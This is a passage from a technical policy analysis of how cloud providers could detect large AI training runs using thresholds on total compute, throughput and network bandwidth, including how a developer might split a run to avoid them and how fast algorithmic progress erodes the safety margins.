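With a margin of 10, the provider would only have to look at the few customers with thousands of chips. But splitting a run would be fairly easy to organise, and the margin would be useless for the EU limit because C would equal the limit. A margin of 1,000 would make splitting a run extremely laborious, but a customer with about a hundred H100s would cross the threshold in a month, and many university groups and ordinary companies have that many.

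Splitting a workload into more pieces also makes a provider more likely to notice it, because at least one provider may have to host more of the related jobs. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model. If there were nine, then at a margin of 100 at least one of them would host 12 or more of the 101 pieces. At a margin of 10, no provider would need to host more than two.

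This reasoning is weakened by the fact that the assumption is about complete runs. Far more companies can supply 1,000 H100s for a month than can supply 50,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 1,000 H100s draws about one megawatt, and that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least that large. Only some of them hold AI chips, but it would be surprising if those that do belonged to fewer than ten companies. A small C therefore works well only if smaller providers also take part in the scheme.

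Time also limits a developer who splits a training run. If 101 pieces of a month each ran one after another, the model would take more than eight years to train. To finish sooner, the developer would need to use larger clusters or run many pieces at once. Larger clusters have higher throughput, and simultaneous pieces have to exchange data, so detection does not have to rely on C alone.

### Errors that use up the margin

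The count of 101 pieces assumes that the provider measures each piece correctly. In practice, part of the margin has to cover measurement errors, and only the rest can be used to detect split workloads.

The largest errors probably come from estimating utilisation, which usually ranges from 20% to 60%. A provider that assumes 20% for a customer who achieves 60% will underestimate the computation by a factor of three. A piece of almost 3 × 10^24 operations would then look like one of just under 10^24, and the customer could split the workload into 34 pieces instead of 101.

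A provider can avoid this error by assuming full utilisation, as Seferis and Fist's procedure does by using each workload's theoretical operations. It would then flag a customer after 280,000 H100-hours instead of 700,000. At a true utilisation of 40%, the workload would have performed only 4 × 10^23 operations by then, so a customer would have to divide a run into more than 250 pieces to avoid being flagged. However, the provider would now overestimate everyone's training compute, so it would miss fewer runs but raise more false alarms. Seferis and Fist prefer this because they think an unnecessary inspection does less harm than an undetected training run.

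A provider that uses the 16-bit peak rate to estimate the compute of a customer training in 8-bit will count only about half the operations. The draft treaty counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 10^24 operations in 8-bit count as the full 10^24. This rule settles the legal total, but a provider still has to find out which format the customer used or assume the fastest one.

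Computation after pre-training (the main run on large amounts of text) is easy to overlook because some of it does not look like training. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses inference to produce the model's attempts at a task. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated how developers should divide a fixed amount of computation between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Leading models are more than a thousand times larger, so these percentages may not apply to them, but the share was still rising at the largest size tested. If a provider missed 28% of a run whose legal total was 10^26 operations, it would see only 7.2 × 10^25.

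Suppose the provider makes all three errors at once, underestimating compute by a factor of three because of utilisation and a factor of two because of the number format, and overlooking 28% of the computation. The margin of 100 then shrinks to 12, which is still enough to make a divided run awkward. The EU margin of 10 shrinks to 1.2, so even an undivided run at the limit would only just cross the threshold. A provider that wants to enforce the EU limit should therefore use theoretical peak figures for the fastest format or choose a C closer to 10^23.

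Providers can also overestimate training compute. Egan and Heim point out that developers refine their models through repeated trials, so their total chip use could be two to four times the training compute. A provider that adds up invoices will count all of it, which makes false alarms more likely but does not reduce the margin for split workloads.

### How fast algorithmic progress erodes the margin

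Better training methods matter for C if the regulator wants to find models as capable as those the law was meant to cover when it was written. The run needed to train such a model gets smaller every year, and the margin shrinks with it. If the regulator only wants to enforce a law based on operation counts, better methods make no difference, because a run of 10^26 operations is reportable however capable the model is, and hiding it at a C of 10^24 still requires splitting it into 101 pieces.

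Seferis and Fist assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a hundredfold margin would disappear in log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years. The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023, so the margin would be gone around the start of 2028. In December 2026, a C of 10^24 would still detect a single workload that produced a model as capable as a 10^26 model from 2023, but not if the work were split into five equal parts.

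The rate of three per year comes from work published in 2024, and newer estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computation alone, and attributed the remaining improvement to better methods. Its central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Much of that uncertainty comes from the Llama 3.1 models, which on their own imply a factor of 20, while the two older generations imply four or five. Using only the models that made the best use of their computation gives a factor of nine.

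Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They separated progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress reduced the computation needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period. Measured between the midpoints of those parts, this is a factor of about 3.5 per year, close to the rate Seferis and Fist assume.

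The study's other findings are more troubling for a fixed threshold. Some developers used computation up to 61 times more efficiently than others, especially for smaller models. Even within one company, and after allowing for release dates, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If efficiency triples each year, a 61-fold gap equals almost four years of progress. The same value of C can therefore be generous for one customer and much too high for another on the same day. Part of the gap may not be real, because the study counts only a model's own parameters and training tokens. If a company trained a small model on text generated by a large one, the figures would omit the computation used to generate that text, although some of it could count under the EU rules.

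Algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of recent years. Earlier literature had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 100 in small runs. Most of the difference came from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, whose advantage over the previous design grew with the amount of computation. Their largest models had only about 29 million parameters, so their conclusions about large runs are extrapolations. If they are right, a low threshold such as 10^22 goes out of date more slowly than a high one such as 10^26, and a single yearly rate is wrong for at least one of them.

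| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis | Years to offset a margin of 10 | Years to offset 100 | Years to offset 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small runs, 2012–2023 | More than 5.5 | More than 11 | More than 16 |
| 3× | Seferis and Fist, assumption | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| About 3.5× | Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
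| 9× | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

Estimates of the rate still differ by a factor of ten between sources, according to Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The rate may also change as AI systems do more of the research. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, this led to progress that kept accelerating even with no additional chips or human researchers. If that happened, no fixed margin would last long.

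Better hardware makes monitoring slightly harder. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that operations per dollar increase by a factor of about 1.3 each year, on top of the gains from better methods. They conclude that monitoring has to cover more computing power over time or cover a large amount from the start.

Lowering C covers more workloads. To keep pace with progress of a factor of three per year, a regulator would have to divide C by ten about every two years. Two such cuts would take it from 10^24 to 10^22, which 16 H100s can perform in under three weeks at 40% utilisation. A threshold that low would flag many small research projects, so lowering C can keep up with progress for a few years but not indefinitely.

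### Levels that others have proposed

Egan and Heim wanted identity checks to begin at the amount of computation used to train leading models of 2023, such as Claude 2 or GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25 operations), and proposed no large margin for split workloads. Providers would receive warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. To counter splitting, Egan and Heim relied on providers recognising one customer behind several accounts, companies sharing information, and government spot checks.

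They thought small margins would be enough because they expected most customers to use far less than the threshold, a few to use far more, and hardly any to fall in between. That expectation no longer holds. DeepSeek-V4's main training run took about 48% of the estimate for GPT-4, and would have ended just short of the first warning. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025, and noted that many capable models were only slightly above it. With so many jobs in the middle range, a medium-sized one no longer stands out.

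Two months after that proposal, Heim and Egan supported the government's higher figure of 10^26 in their comment to the Commerce Department. Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, but both wrote in a personal capacity. They also advised monitoring use below the threshold by having providers report to the department every six months how much computing power they had sold to each region. A sudden rise in medium-sized jobs from one country might be a sign of structuring. The reports would cost little and reveal little about any individual customer, but they could not identify a particular run, and one divided run would probably not stand out from a region's ordinary business.

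Their other, more targeted suggestion was that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. They would use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies compare lists and learn only which entries appear on both. A provider would find out that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of computing power elsewhere, but nothing about its rivals' other customers. That would help with US antitrust law, which may restrict what competitors can tell each other. They do not specify how close to the threshold a customer must be. If providers used the 50% warning level, the margin would be 2, and a customer who divided a run into three would never appear on a list.

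The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter, because its purpose is to stop the development of superhuman AI and not merely to find unreported models. It has four numerical limits:

- Developers would need approval and monitoring for any training run above 10^22 operations.
- Runs above 10^24 would be illegal. This covers all kinds of training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
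- For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the ban would begin at 10^23.
- Countries would have to register and monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Unlike most proposals, this one gives reasons for its numbers. The lowest limit is high enough that hobbyists should not exceed it by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. The ban at 10^24 is below the point where the team expects current methods to produce dangerous models, which leaves some room for better methods. Further training has a stricter limit because the weights of many large models are already public. Nobody can recall those models, but a treaty could stop people from changing them substantially.

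The limit on chips is meant to support the limits on training. According to the draft, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. That assumes they run at their theoretical peak; at 40% utilisation, they would take about 18 days. To reach the banned level of 10^24, the same chips would need two years at peak or five years at 40%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the team added a limit on the chips' total memory to make secret training across many small sites harder.

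The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, so that its limits lasted longer, and let the head of its technical body change them immediately for up to 30 days in an emergency. A cloud provider has neither power, so its margin has to allow for whatever algorithmic progress the rest of the world makes.

### Where the factor of 100 comes from

Seferis and Fist write that the thresholds for a single workload should be "few orders of magnitude less" than those for leading models. They explain that C must be lower than the limit because the pieces of a split workload add up, but not why it should be 100 times lower rather than 30 or 500. They do not estimate how many pieces a developer could manage, what each additional piece would cost, or how many customers a given C would flag.

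The same factor appears in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of the proposals give no level for training compute, and the other four would ban training above levels that range from 10^24 to 10^27. Three of those four also set a lower level at which licensing or monitoring begins, and in each case it is exactly a hundredth of the level for a ban. This is not independent support for a factor of 100. The ban levels differ by up to a factor of 1,000, so they can hardly reflect the same danger. One hundred is also a convenient round number, and Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses.

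The factor of 100 is therefore a judgement, but a reasonable one for the US limit. It leaves a margin of about 12 even if the provider makes every measurement error described above, and it sets C at a level where customers are spending millions of dollars. The same C was never derived for the EU limit, where it leaves almost no margin. Providers could replace some of the guesswork with evidence by using their billing records to count the customers and groups of linked accounts that fall between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, a count Seferis and Fist did not have.

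## Throughput and the time a training run can take

A provider that monitors only each job's total compute can miss a fast training run split into separate jobs. About 38,000 H100s at 34% utilisation can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. They pass C, the detection threshold of 10^24 operations, after about 22 hours. If the developer split the run into 20-hour jobs that seemed unrelated, none would cross C, and the developer would still have a model in three months. The jobs would still stand out for their speed, because each would occupy 38,000 chips.

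Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate throughput as well as total operations. Even if a customer trains a model in stages with several providers, each provider can see that the customer is computing at a rate typical of a reportable run.

A provider also knows a job's throughput almost as soon as the job starts. For an undivided run, the throughput threshold R (derived below) gives at most 13 days of extra warning, because a workload running exactly at R takes 13 days to reach C and faster workloads take less. The gain would be much larger for a provider that had set C near the legal limit and would otherwise notice the run only towards its end. Some proposals accept late detection. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system in which chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights and inspectors later check a sample of chips for violations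 over the previous few months, by which time the developer may already have the model.

### Deriving R

The threshold follows from a decision about how quickly anyone should be able to complete a reportable run without raising an alarm:

R = reporting limit ÷ shortest acceptable time

Seferis and Fist give no number for R, but they want it low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three to four years. Dividing the US limit of 10^26 operations by 3.5 years, or 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, gives an R of about 9 × 10^17 OP/s. Roughly 900 H100s reach that rate at their theoretical 16-bit peak, or 2,300 at 40% utilisation. For the EU limit of 10^25, R is about 9 × 10^16 OP/s, which takes about 90 H100s at peak or 230 at 40% utilisation.

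The 40% figure is close to what Meta achieved on its largest runs. An online comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s and 39% for Llama 4 on 32,000.

Seferis and Fist do not make clear whether R should be based on the legal limit or the size of the leading models. If the largest run of 2026 took around 4 × 10^27 operations, an R based on it would be forty times higher than one based on the legal limit, and a customer just below that threshold could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A provider that wants to enforce the law has to base R on the legal limit.

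The table shows the throughput needed to finish a reportable run in various times, several of which come from the estimates discussed below.

| Time to finish | Throughput for 10^26 operations | H100s at 40% utilisation | H100s at 40% for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1.2 × 10^19 OP/s | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| 4.5 months | 8.4 × 10^18 OP/s | 21,000 | 2,100 |
| 8.6 months | 4.4 × 10^18 OP/s | 11,000 | 1,100 |
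| 18 months | 2.1 × 10^18 OP/s | 5,300 | 530 |
| 740 days | 1.6 × 10^18 OP/s | 4,000 | 400 |
| 3.5 years (R) | 9 × 10^17 OP/s | 2,300 | 230 |

Seferis and Fist's procedure divides a workload's theoretical operations by its duration, which gives the number of rented chips multiplied by their peak speed. On that basis, the US throughput threshold is equivalent to about 900 H100s, regardless of how much of their capacity is used. Olmo 3.1, trained on 1,024 H100s, would have slightly exceeded it, with a theoretical throughput of 1.0 × 10^18 OP/s. Its actual throughput was about 2.4 × 10^17 OP/s, roughly a quarter of the threshold, and the whole run used about 1% of the US limit on total operations.

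Using theoretical throughput therefore means inspecting some developers who are far below the limit, but relying on estimated utilisation could miss large runs. For example, a run that reaches 10^26 operations in 18 months has a throughput of 2.3 times R, but it would appear to be below R if the provider underestimated utilisation by a factor of three.

### Why a very long run is a poor choice

Seferis and Fist assume that developers want to finish training within about 18 months, a figure they take from *The longest training run*, an Epoch AI study by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022). They call a scheme "effectively safe" if it forces an unreported run to take three years or more, because by then other developers will have moved ahead and regulators will have had time to react.

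The study considers a developer with a fixed budget who wants to perform as many operations as possible by a certain date. If the developer starts later, the same money buys better chips, but there is less time to use them. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a rate g_H, delaying the start by a short time *d* increases computing power by a fraction g_H × *d* and shortens a run of length *T* by a fraction *d* ÷ *T*. The two effects cancel when *T* = 1/g_H, which is 3.6 years using the study's estimate of 0.281 a year for g_H. A developer planning a run longer than that would do better to start later.

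Training methods also improve, and budgets grow, so a developer has further reasons to wait. The growth rates add together:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_S is the rate at which training methods (software) improve, and g_I is the rate at which spending on training grows. Each of the three rates is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If methods become three times as efficient each year, g_S is ln 3, or about 1.10. Using ordinary percentage growth in the formula instead would make the result much too short.

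One reader of *The longest training run* compared this to the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and in 1998 still expected to need another five years. Craig Venter then founded a company to sequence the genome in two years with newer technology. The project adopted the same technology, and both finished a first draft at about the same time.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, applied the formula to two scenarios. The first uses current growth rates. The second assumes that countries have adopted the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which is meant to stop progress in AI hardware and methods completely. Rahman thought a partial slowdown was more realistic and chose the second scenario's growth rates after corresponding with the treaty's drafters.

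| | Current growth per year | Logarithmic rate | Growth per year under the treaty | Logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar (g_H) | 1.37× | 0.315 | 1.06× | 0.058 |
| Training methods (g_S) | 3× | 1.099 | 1.5× | 0.405 |
| Spending (g_I) | 3.5× | 1.253 | 1.03× | 0.030 |
| Sum | | 2.667 | | 0.493 |
| Longest useful run (T) | | 0.375 years, or 4.5 months | | 2.03 years, or 740 days |

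At current growth rates, Seferis and Fist's 18 months is therefore four times the longest useful run, and it exceeds even the 2022 study's maximum of 14 to 15 months. Under the treaty, however, 18 months would be too short, because a two-year run could still make sense. An R based on 3.5 years covers both situations. A developer would need 1.7 times R to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 740 days.

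If progress stopped, all three rates would be zero and the formula would set no maximum. A regulator that slowed AI development would have to lower R to keep the same protection.

The threshold also changes the best length of a training run for a developer who wants to stay below it. Waiting for better chips or a larger budget no longer helps, because R caps the number of operations per second. The only remaining reason to wait is that methods improve, so the best length becomes 1/g_S, or about 11 months at current rates. A developer running just under R would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, a quarter of the US limit. Continuing to 10^26 would take 3.5 years, and a competitor who started near the end of that period with newer methods could match the result using about 2 × 10^24 operations.

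### Do developers behave this way?

The formula poorly describes how developers plan. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 research programme, compared it with 95 past training runs. The average run used a chip more than two and a half years old, although the formula assumes that developers wait to buy the newest. Longer runs also tended to get more computation per dollar, which suggests that many developers could have gained by training for longer. Researchers from the open-source group EleutherAI explained that progress in hardware and methods is too hard to predict to plan around.

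The data fit the study's estimates of the maximum better. The longest run took six months, which rules out the shortest estimate at the time, 5.4 months, but is consistent with the others. A member of Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of releasing late, but that a maximum of about a year should still be roughly right.

Another objection is that developers can save a partly trained model and continue on newer chips or with better methods, so a long run need not become outdated. Epoch AI has partly accepted this. In its updated estimate, developers add newly bought chips during a run, so growing budgets are no longer a reason to wait. Leaving out g_I raises the maximum to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. A more detailed calculation that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026 gives 10.2 months.

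New methods are harder to adopt midway through a run, since a model's design is largely fixed at the start. One reader commenting on *The longest training run* cited OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, which the company kept modifying as it trained. When OpenAI retrained the system from scratch with the final design, it needed only 20% as much training.

Training runs are also getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that at that rate it would reach the nine-month maximum around 2027. This does not undermine R, because a run of 10^26 operations spread over nine months still has more than four times the threshold throughput.

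The formula may not apply to cloud customers. Sevilla and colleagues point out that someone who rents a small share of a provider's chips has no hardware to pay off, so the best strategy is to wait until shortly before the deadline and train briefly on a very large number of chips. This incentive makes R more useful because it pushes renters towards high throughput, which a provider can see.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that an outdated model is safe. One of the study's authors wrote that highly capable models trained for years in secret were unlikely to catch people off guard. That is reassuring if the concern is a secret developer overtaking everyone else, but a model that can help someone build a weapon keeps that ability even when better models exist. A slow run gives regulators and defenders time to prepare, and the value of R depends on whether they use that time.

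### The cluster limit of 10^20 operations per second

The cluster limit in the 2023 executive order and the Commerce Department's later proposal is also a throughput. It is a theoretical maximum of 10^20 OP/s, about 110 times R.

At 40% utilisation, a cluster at this limit performs 4 × 10^19 OP/s and reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster a tenth as large, with about 10,000 H100s, takes 290 days, or slightly more than nine months, which is still close to the range that Epoch AI considers sensible. Owners of clusters between these two sizes could therefore have trained reportable models in a normal amount of time without having to report the cluster. The same two clusters would reach the EU limit in about three days and 29 days.

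The limit would have to be nineteen times lower, about 5 × 10^18 OP/s, to include every cluster that could perform 10^26 operations in 18 months at 40% utilisation. The newer US limit on remote access to chips is lower still, at about 750 H100s, which have a peak throughput of about four-fifths of R.

Better chips don't narrow this gap, because the limits for clusters and models are both fixed numbers, but they do make large clusters cheaper. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, the price of a cluster at the limit halves about every 2.2 years. More companies would then have clusters above the limit, including many that only serve users, while somewhat smaller clusters could still train reportable models.

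Heim and colleagues accepted that the cluster limit would miss some clusters capable of training leading models, but thought it would still help the government identify the companies it needed to deal with. It would also have shown which clusters could complete a reportable run within a month, which is too fast for periodic reports to catch reliably. Under the quarterly schedule in the Federal Register proposal, a developer that changed its plans just after filing could start and finish a 29-day run before the next report.

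The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) raised this problem in its comments on the proposal. It recommended that companies report unexpected training runs promptly, for example within one business week, and that the interval between regular reports be proportional to the typical length of large runs. MIRI also wanted cluster owners to supply information about customers who used less than the reportable amount of computing power, in case they were trying to avoid the requirements. The government could have used a register of large clusters to identify which owners to ask.

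### Workloads that run at the same time

Seferis and Fist include a margin for split runs in C but not in R, because they consider throughput "not aggregative". This is correct for workloads that run one after another. Ten jobs in sequence, each at 5 × 10^17 OP/s, have an average throughput of 5 × 10^17 OP/s, and any pauses between jobs lower that average.

Ten of those jobs running in parallel perform a combined 5 × 10^18 OP/s, more than five times R, and could complete 10^26 operations in under eight months. Seferis and Fist's procedure for linking workloads accounts for this by comparing the combined throughput of parallel jobs with R. But it considers only workloads that an earlier step has marked as possible training, so it leaves out any job that is below the single-workload thresholds for compute, throughput and bandwidth.

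Each of the ten jobs would still pass C, the threshold for total compute, of 10^24 operations after 23 days, with a tenth of the run complete, and the provider would then include it. To stay below both C and R, the customer would have to split the run into more than 100 parts, whether they ran at the same time or in sequence. A provider could get an earlier warning by using a lower R for single workloads. With a margin of ten, this R would be about 90 H100s at peak, the same as the R for the EU limit, and many more ordinary customers would exceed it.

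### Ordinary jobs above the threshold

Even without that margin, any job on more than about 900 H100s exceeds R in its first hour. Companies use that many chips to answer users' questions or to run batches of small experiments. Heim and colleagues note that graphics and scientific computing sometimes use AI chips too, so a large film-rendering job or climate simulation could also exceed the threshold. An hour on 1,000 H100s costs $5,000 at $5 per chip-hour and amounts to at most 3.6 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.004% of the US limit.

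Such customers hold a large share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI computing power in 2025.

A provider could avoid many of these alarms by waiting before it acts on high throughput. A fixed waiting period would suit some workloads badly, because a week is about 0.5% of a 3.5-year run at R but almost a quarter of a 29-day run on a cluster at the 10^20 limit. It would be better to wait until a workload has performed a certain number of operations. With a minimum of 10^23, for example, the provider would flag a workload at R after about 31 hours and one on the large cluster after 42 minutes.

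This would remove short tests and simulations from the list. A chatbot service that occupies 1,000 H100s for months would stay on it, because a provider cannot tell from throughput alone whether those chips are training one model together or answering thousands of separate questions.

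## Network bandwidth inside a cluster

Training, unlike inference, needs a constant exchange of gradients, so a provider can use the network to distinguish between two customers who rent the same number of chips for the same length of time. Seferis and Fist use a bandwidth threshold, B, for this purpose and apply it to the capacity of the links between servers. Other rules and proposals define "bandwidth" differently, and the definition greatly affects what a provider would detect.

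### Three quantities called bandwidth

The capacity of a link between servers is fixed once the provider has built the cluster, while the measured traffic across it depends on the job. Chips inside one server have much faster connections, such as Nvidia's NVLink. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) puts these internal connections at more than 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and individual links between servers at 25 to 200 GB/s.

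Units add to the confusion, because network engineers state capacity in bits, and a byte is eight bits. The 300 Gbit/s threshold in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal is 37.5 GB/s, and the 100 Gbit/s threshold in the 2023 executive order is 12.5 GB/s. An earlier US export rule set a limit of 600 GB/s for the connections between chips, counting both directions together. That is 300 GB/s each way, which is eight times the 2024 threshold, even though 600 is only twice 300.

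The order and the proposal also leave open whether the bandwidth threshold applies to a single link or a whole server. If a server has four chips, each with its own 200 Gbit/s link, every link is below 300 Gbit/s, but the server has 800 Gbit/s in total.

### What a capacity line separates in 2026

Bonato and colleagues treat links of 200 to 800 Gbit/s as the current generation and anything slower as legacy equipment. A threshold of 100 Gbit/s therefore includes practically every recent cluster built for AI. Links of exactly 100 Gbit/s are still found on older or cheaper rented servers, while 400 Gbit/s is an ordinary speed for an AI cluster. The 2024 proposal's threshold of 300 Gbit/s in effect separates two generations of equipment, because manufacturers sell links of 200 and 400 Gbit/s but not 300. If it applied to each link, it would exempt the Swiss supercomputer Alps, where Bonato and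 colleagues recorded several of their jobs and which has 200 Gbit/s links, but would cover the Microsoft cluster in the same study, which has 800 Gbit/s links.

Slower links lengthen some large training runs but don't prevent them, so they are a poor reason for that exemption. Bonato and colleagues recorded the communication in real jobs and calculated how long each would take on faster or slower networks. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 chips, going from 100 to 200 Gbit/s roughly halved the time per training step, and going beyond 800 Gbit/s made little difference. A much larger job, xAI's 314-billion-parameter Grok-1 on 4,096 chips, took almost the same time at any capacity from 10 to 1,600 Gbit/s. These are best-case times because the calculation leaves out congestion. Even so, a developer with 100 Gbit/s links could evidently train a large model.

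The Grok job was much more sensitive to delay. When each message took a millisecond to arrive instead of four microseconds, the calculated time per step rose from about 11 seconds to 31. Delays that long are typical of links between data centres, and a threshold based on capacity does not measure them.

A threshold on network capacity also can't separate training from inference, since providers rent out the same machines for both. Services that run large models often spread each copy over dozens of chips in several servers, so they need fast links too.

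Capacity can show how many chips a customer wants on one fast network. Heim and colleagues regard renting many chips this way as a sign that the customer intends to train at scale. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a study of computing on satellites, estimates that a handful of racks could run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, and assumes 8,000 racks for training one. Fast networks are also expensive, at roughly 20% of the cost of training a leading model according to Bonato and colleagues, so few customers would ask for thousands of connected chips without a reason. The evidence is weaker if the provider gives every customer the same kind of network. Still, the provider knows the capacity before the job starts, so checking it is an easy way to screen jobs early.

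### The export rule that used chip-to-chip bandwidth

In October 2022, the US government set a bandwidth threshold for chip sales to China, which it dropped a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of chips that could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, not counting memory, and had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. TPP is also the measure in the November 2026 rule. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with 600 GB/s and a TPP of 4,992. According to Fortune (2023), the government chose bandwidth because chips with fast connections are especially suitable for combining into data centres and supercomputers.

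Because the rule required both conditions, a manufacturer could escape it by changing only one, so Nvidia could lower a chip's data transfer rate without reducing its computing speed. Within months, Nvidia put a new chip for China, the A800, into production. It exchanged data at 400 GB/s, and Nvidia said customers could not program it to go faster, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The H800 followed, also below 600 GB/s.

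The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap in October 2023. The bureau had concluded that some chips below the old limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It removed "interconnect bandwidth" as a criterion, according to the National Law Review, and kept the TPP threshold of 4,800, which is enough on its own to restrict a chip. It also added a performance density test, which covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have enough computing power for their area. An official told Export Compliance Daily that this was to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get similar performance.

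The episode concerned connections inside a server, so it is only indirect evidence about a threshold for links between servers. But it shows that a threshold based on a specification is weak if manufacturers can lower that specification without making the product much worse for training. A provider could build a cluster with 200 Gbit/s links to stay under a 300 Gbit/s threshold. A threshold on measured traffic is harder to avoid, because copies of a model that train together have to exchange their gradients over some link.

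### How much traffic training produces

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic for training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, a full set of gradients takes up about 1.34 terabytes. Each copy of the model has to send and receive that much after every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is about 134 GB/s in each direction.

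The inference estimate is for a node of 72 chips, each handling up to 10,000 tokens per second. A token takes up about two bytes, so the node's prompts and answers come to about 1.4 MB/s, or roughly 10^6 bytes per second. Training therefore needs around 100,000 times as much communication as inference.

The ten seconds is only a rough guess, but a short derivation shows why the gap should appear for models of any size. Suppose a copy of a model has *P* parameters and processes *T* tokens between exchanges. Processing them takes 6 × *P* × *T* operations, and the exchange then sends 2 × *P* bytes. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1 ÷ (3 × *T*) bytes per operation, and the model's size cancels out. Hence

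traffic per chip = achieved throughput per chip ÷ (3 × tokens per copy between exchanges)

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, provides figures for checking the formula. Meta trained most of Llama 3.1 405B with 128 H100s per copy of the model, and each copy processed 131,072 tokens per step. At about 4 × 10^14 OP/s per chip (40% utilisation), the formula gives 1.0 GB/s per chip. Scher and Thiergart used the size of the gradients and a step time of 6.2 seconds to calculate 131 GB/s for each group of 128 chips, which is also 1.0 GB/s per chip.

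Mixture-of-experts models generate more traffic because every parameter has a gradient but only the active ones add to the computation. The formula's result must be multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters, which is about 33 for DeepSeek-V4. Developers can offset some of this increase by processing more tokens between exchanges.

An average of 1 GB/s per chip is 8 Gbit/s, or 2% of a 400 Gbit/s link. Developers pay for the remaining capacity because the data comes in bursts, and chips may have to wait for a burst to finish. Splitting one copy of a model across servers adds more traffic. But gradient exchange alone can average far below 100 Gbit/s, which is another reason a threshold based on link capacity is a poor test for training.

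### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two rented servers, each with two A100s, joined by a 100 Gbit/s link. They trained two small language models across both servers: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion. For comparison, they ran inference on a 70-billion-parameter language model, an image generator and a video generator. Software on each server recorded the traffic every 15 seconds, and they averaged the readings over five minutes.

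Both training jobs produced 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, although another graph shows training at about 1 GB/s. Text inference produced about 10 kB/s. Image generation came closest to training, with peaks near 700 kB/s at one request every two seconds. Video generation sent less because each clip took a long time to compute. The link's capacity was 12.5 GB/s for every job, so a provider that looked only at capacity could not have told them apart.

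From these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed an alarm at 1 MB/s and another at 2 GB of traffic in an hour. They consider the hourly alarm more reliable because measurements every 15 seconds can't capture short bursts properly. Training at 2 GB/s reaches the hourly limit in one second, while text inference at 10 kB/s would need more than two days. An image service running at 700 kB/s for a full hour would send 2.5 GB and set off the hourly alarm. Training that synchronised only once every 500 steps also set it off.

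Loading a model also causes false alarms. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, which is seventy times the hourly limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing for rare bursts, and point out that loading a model sends data in one direction, while gradients travel in both.

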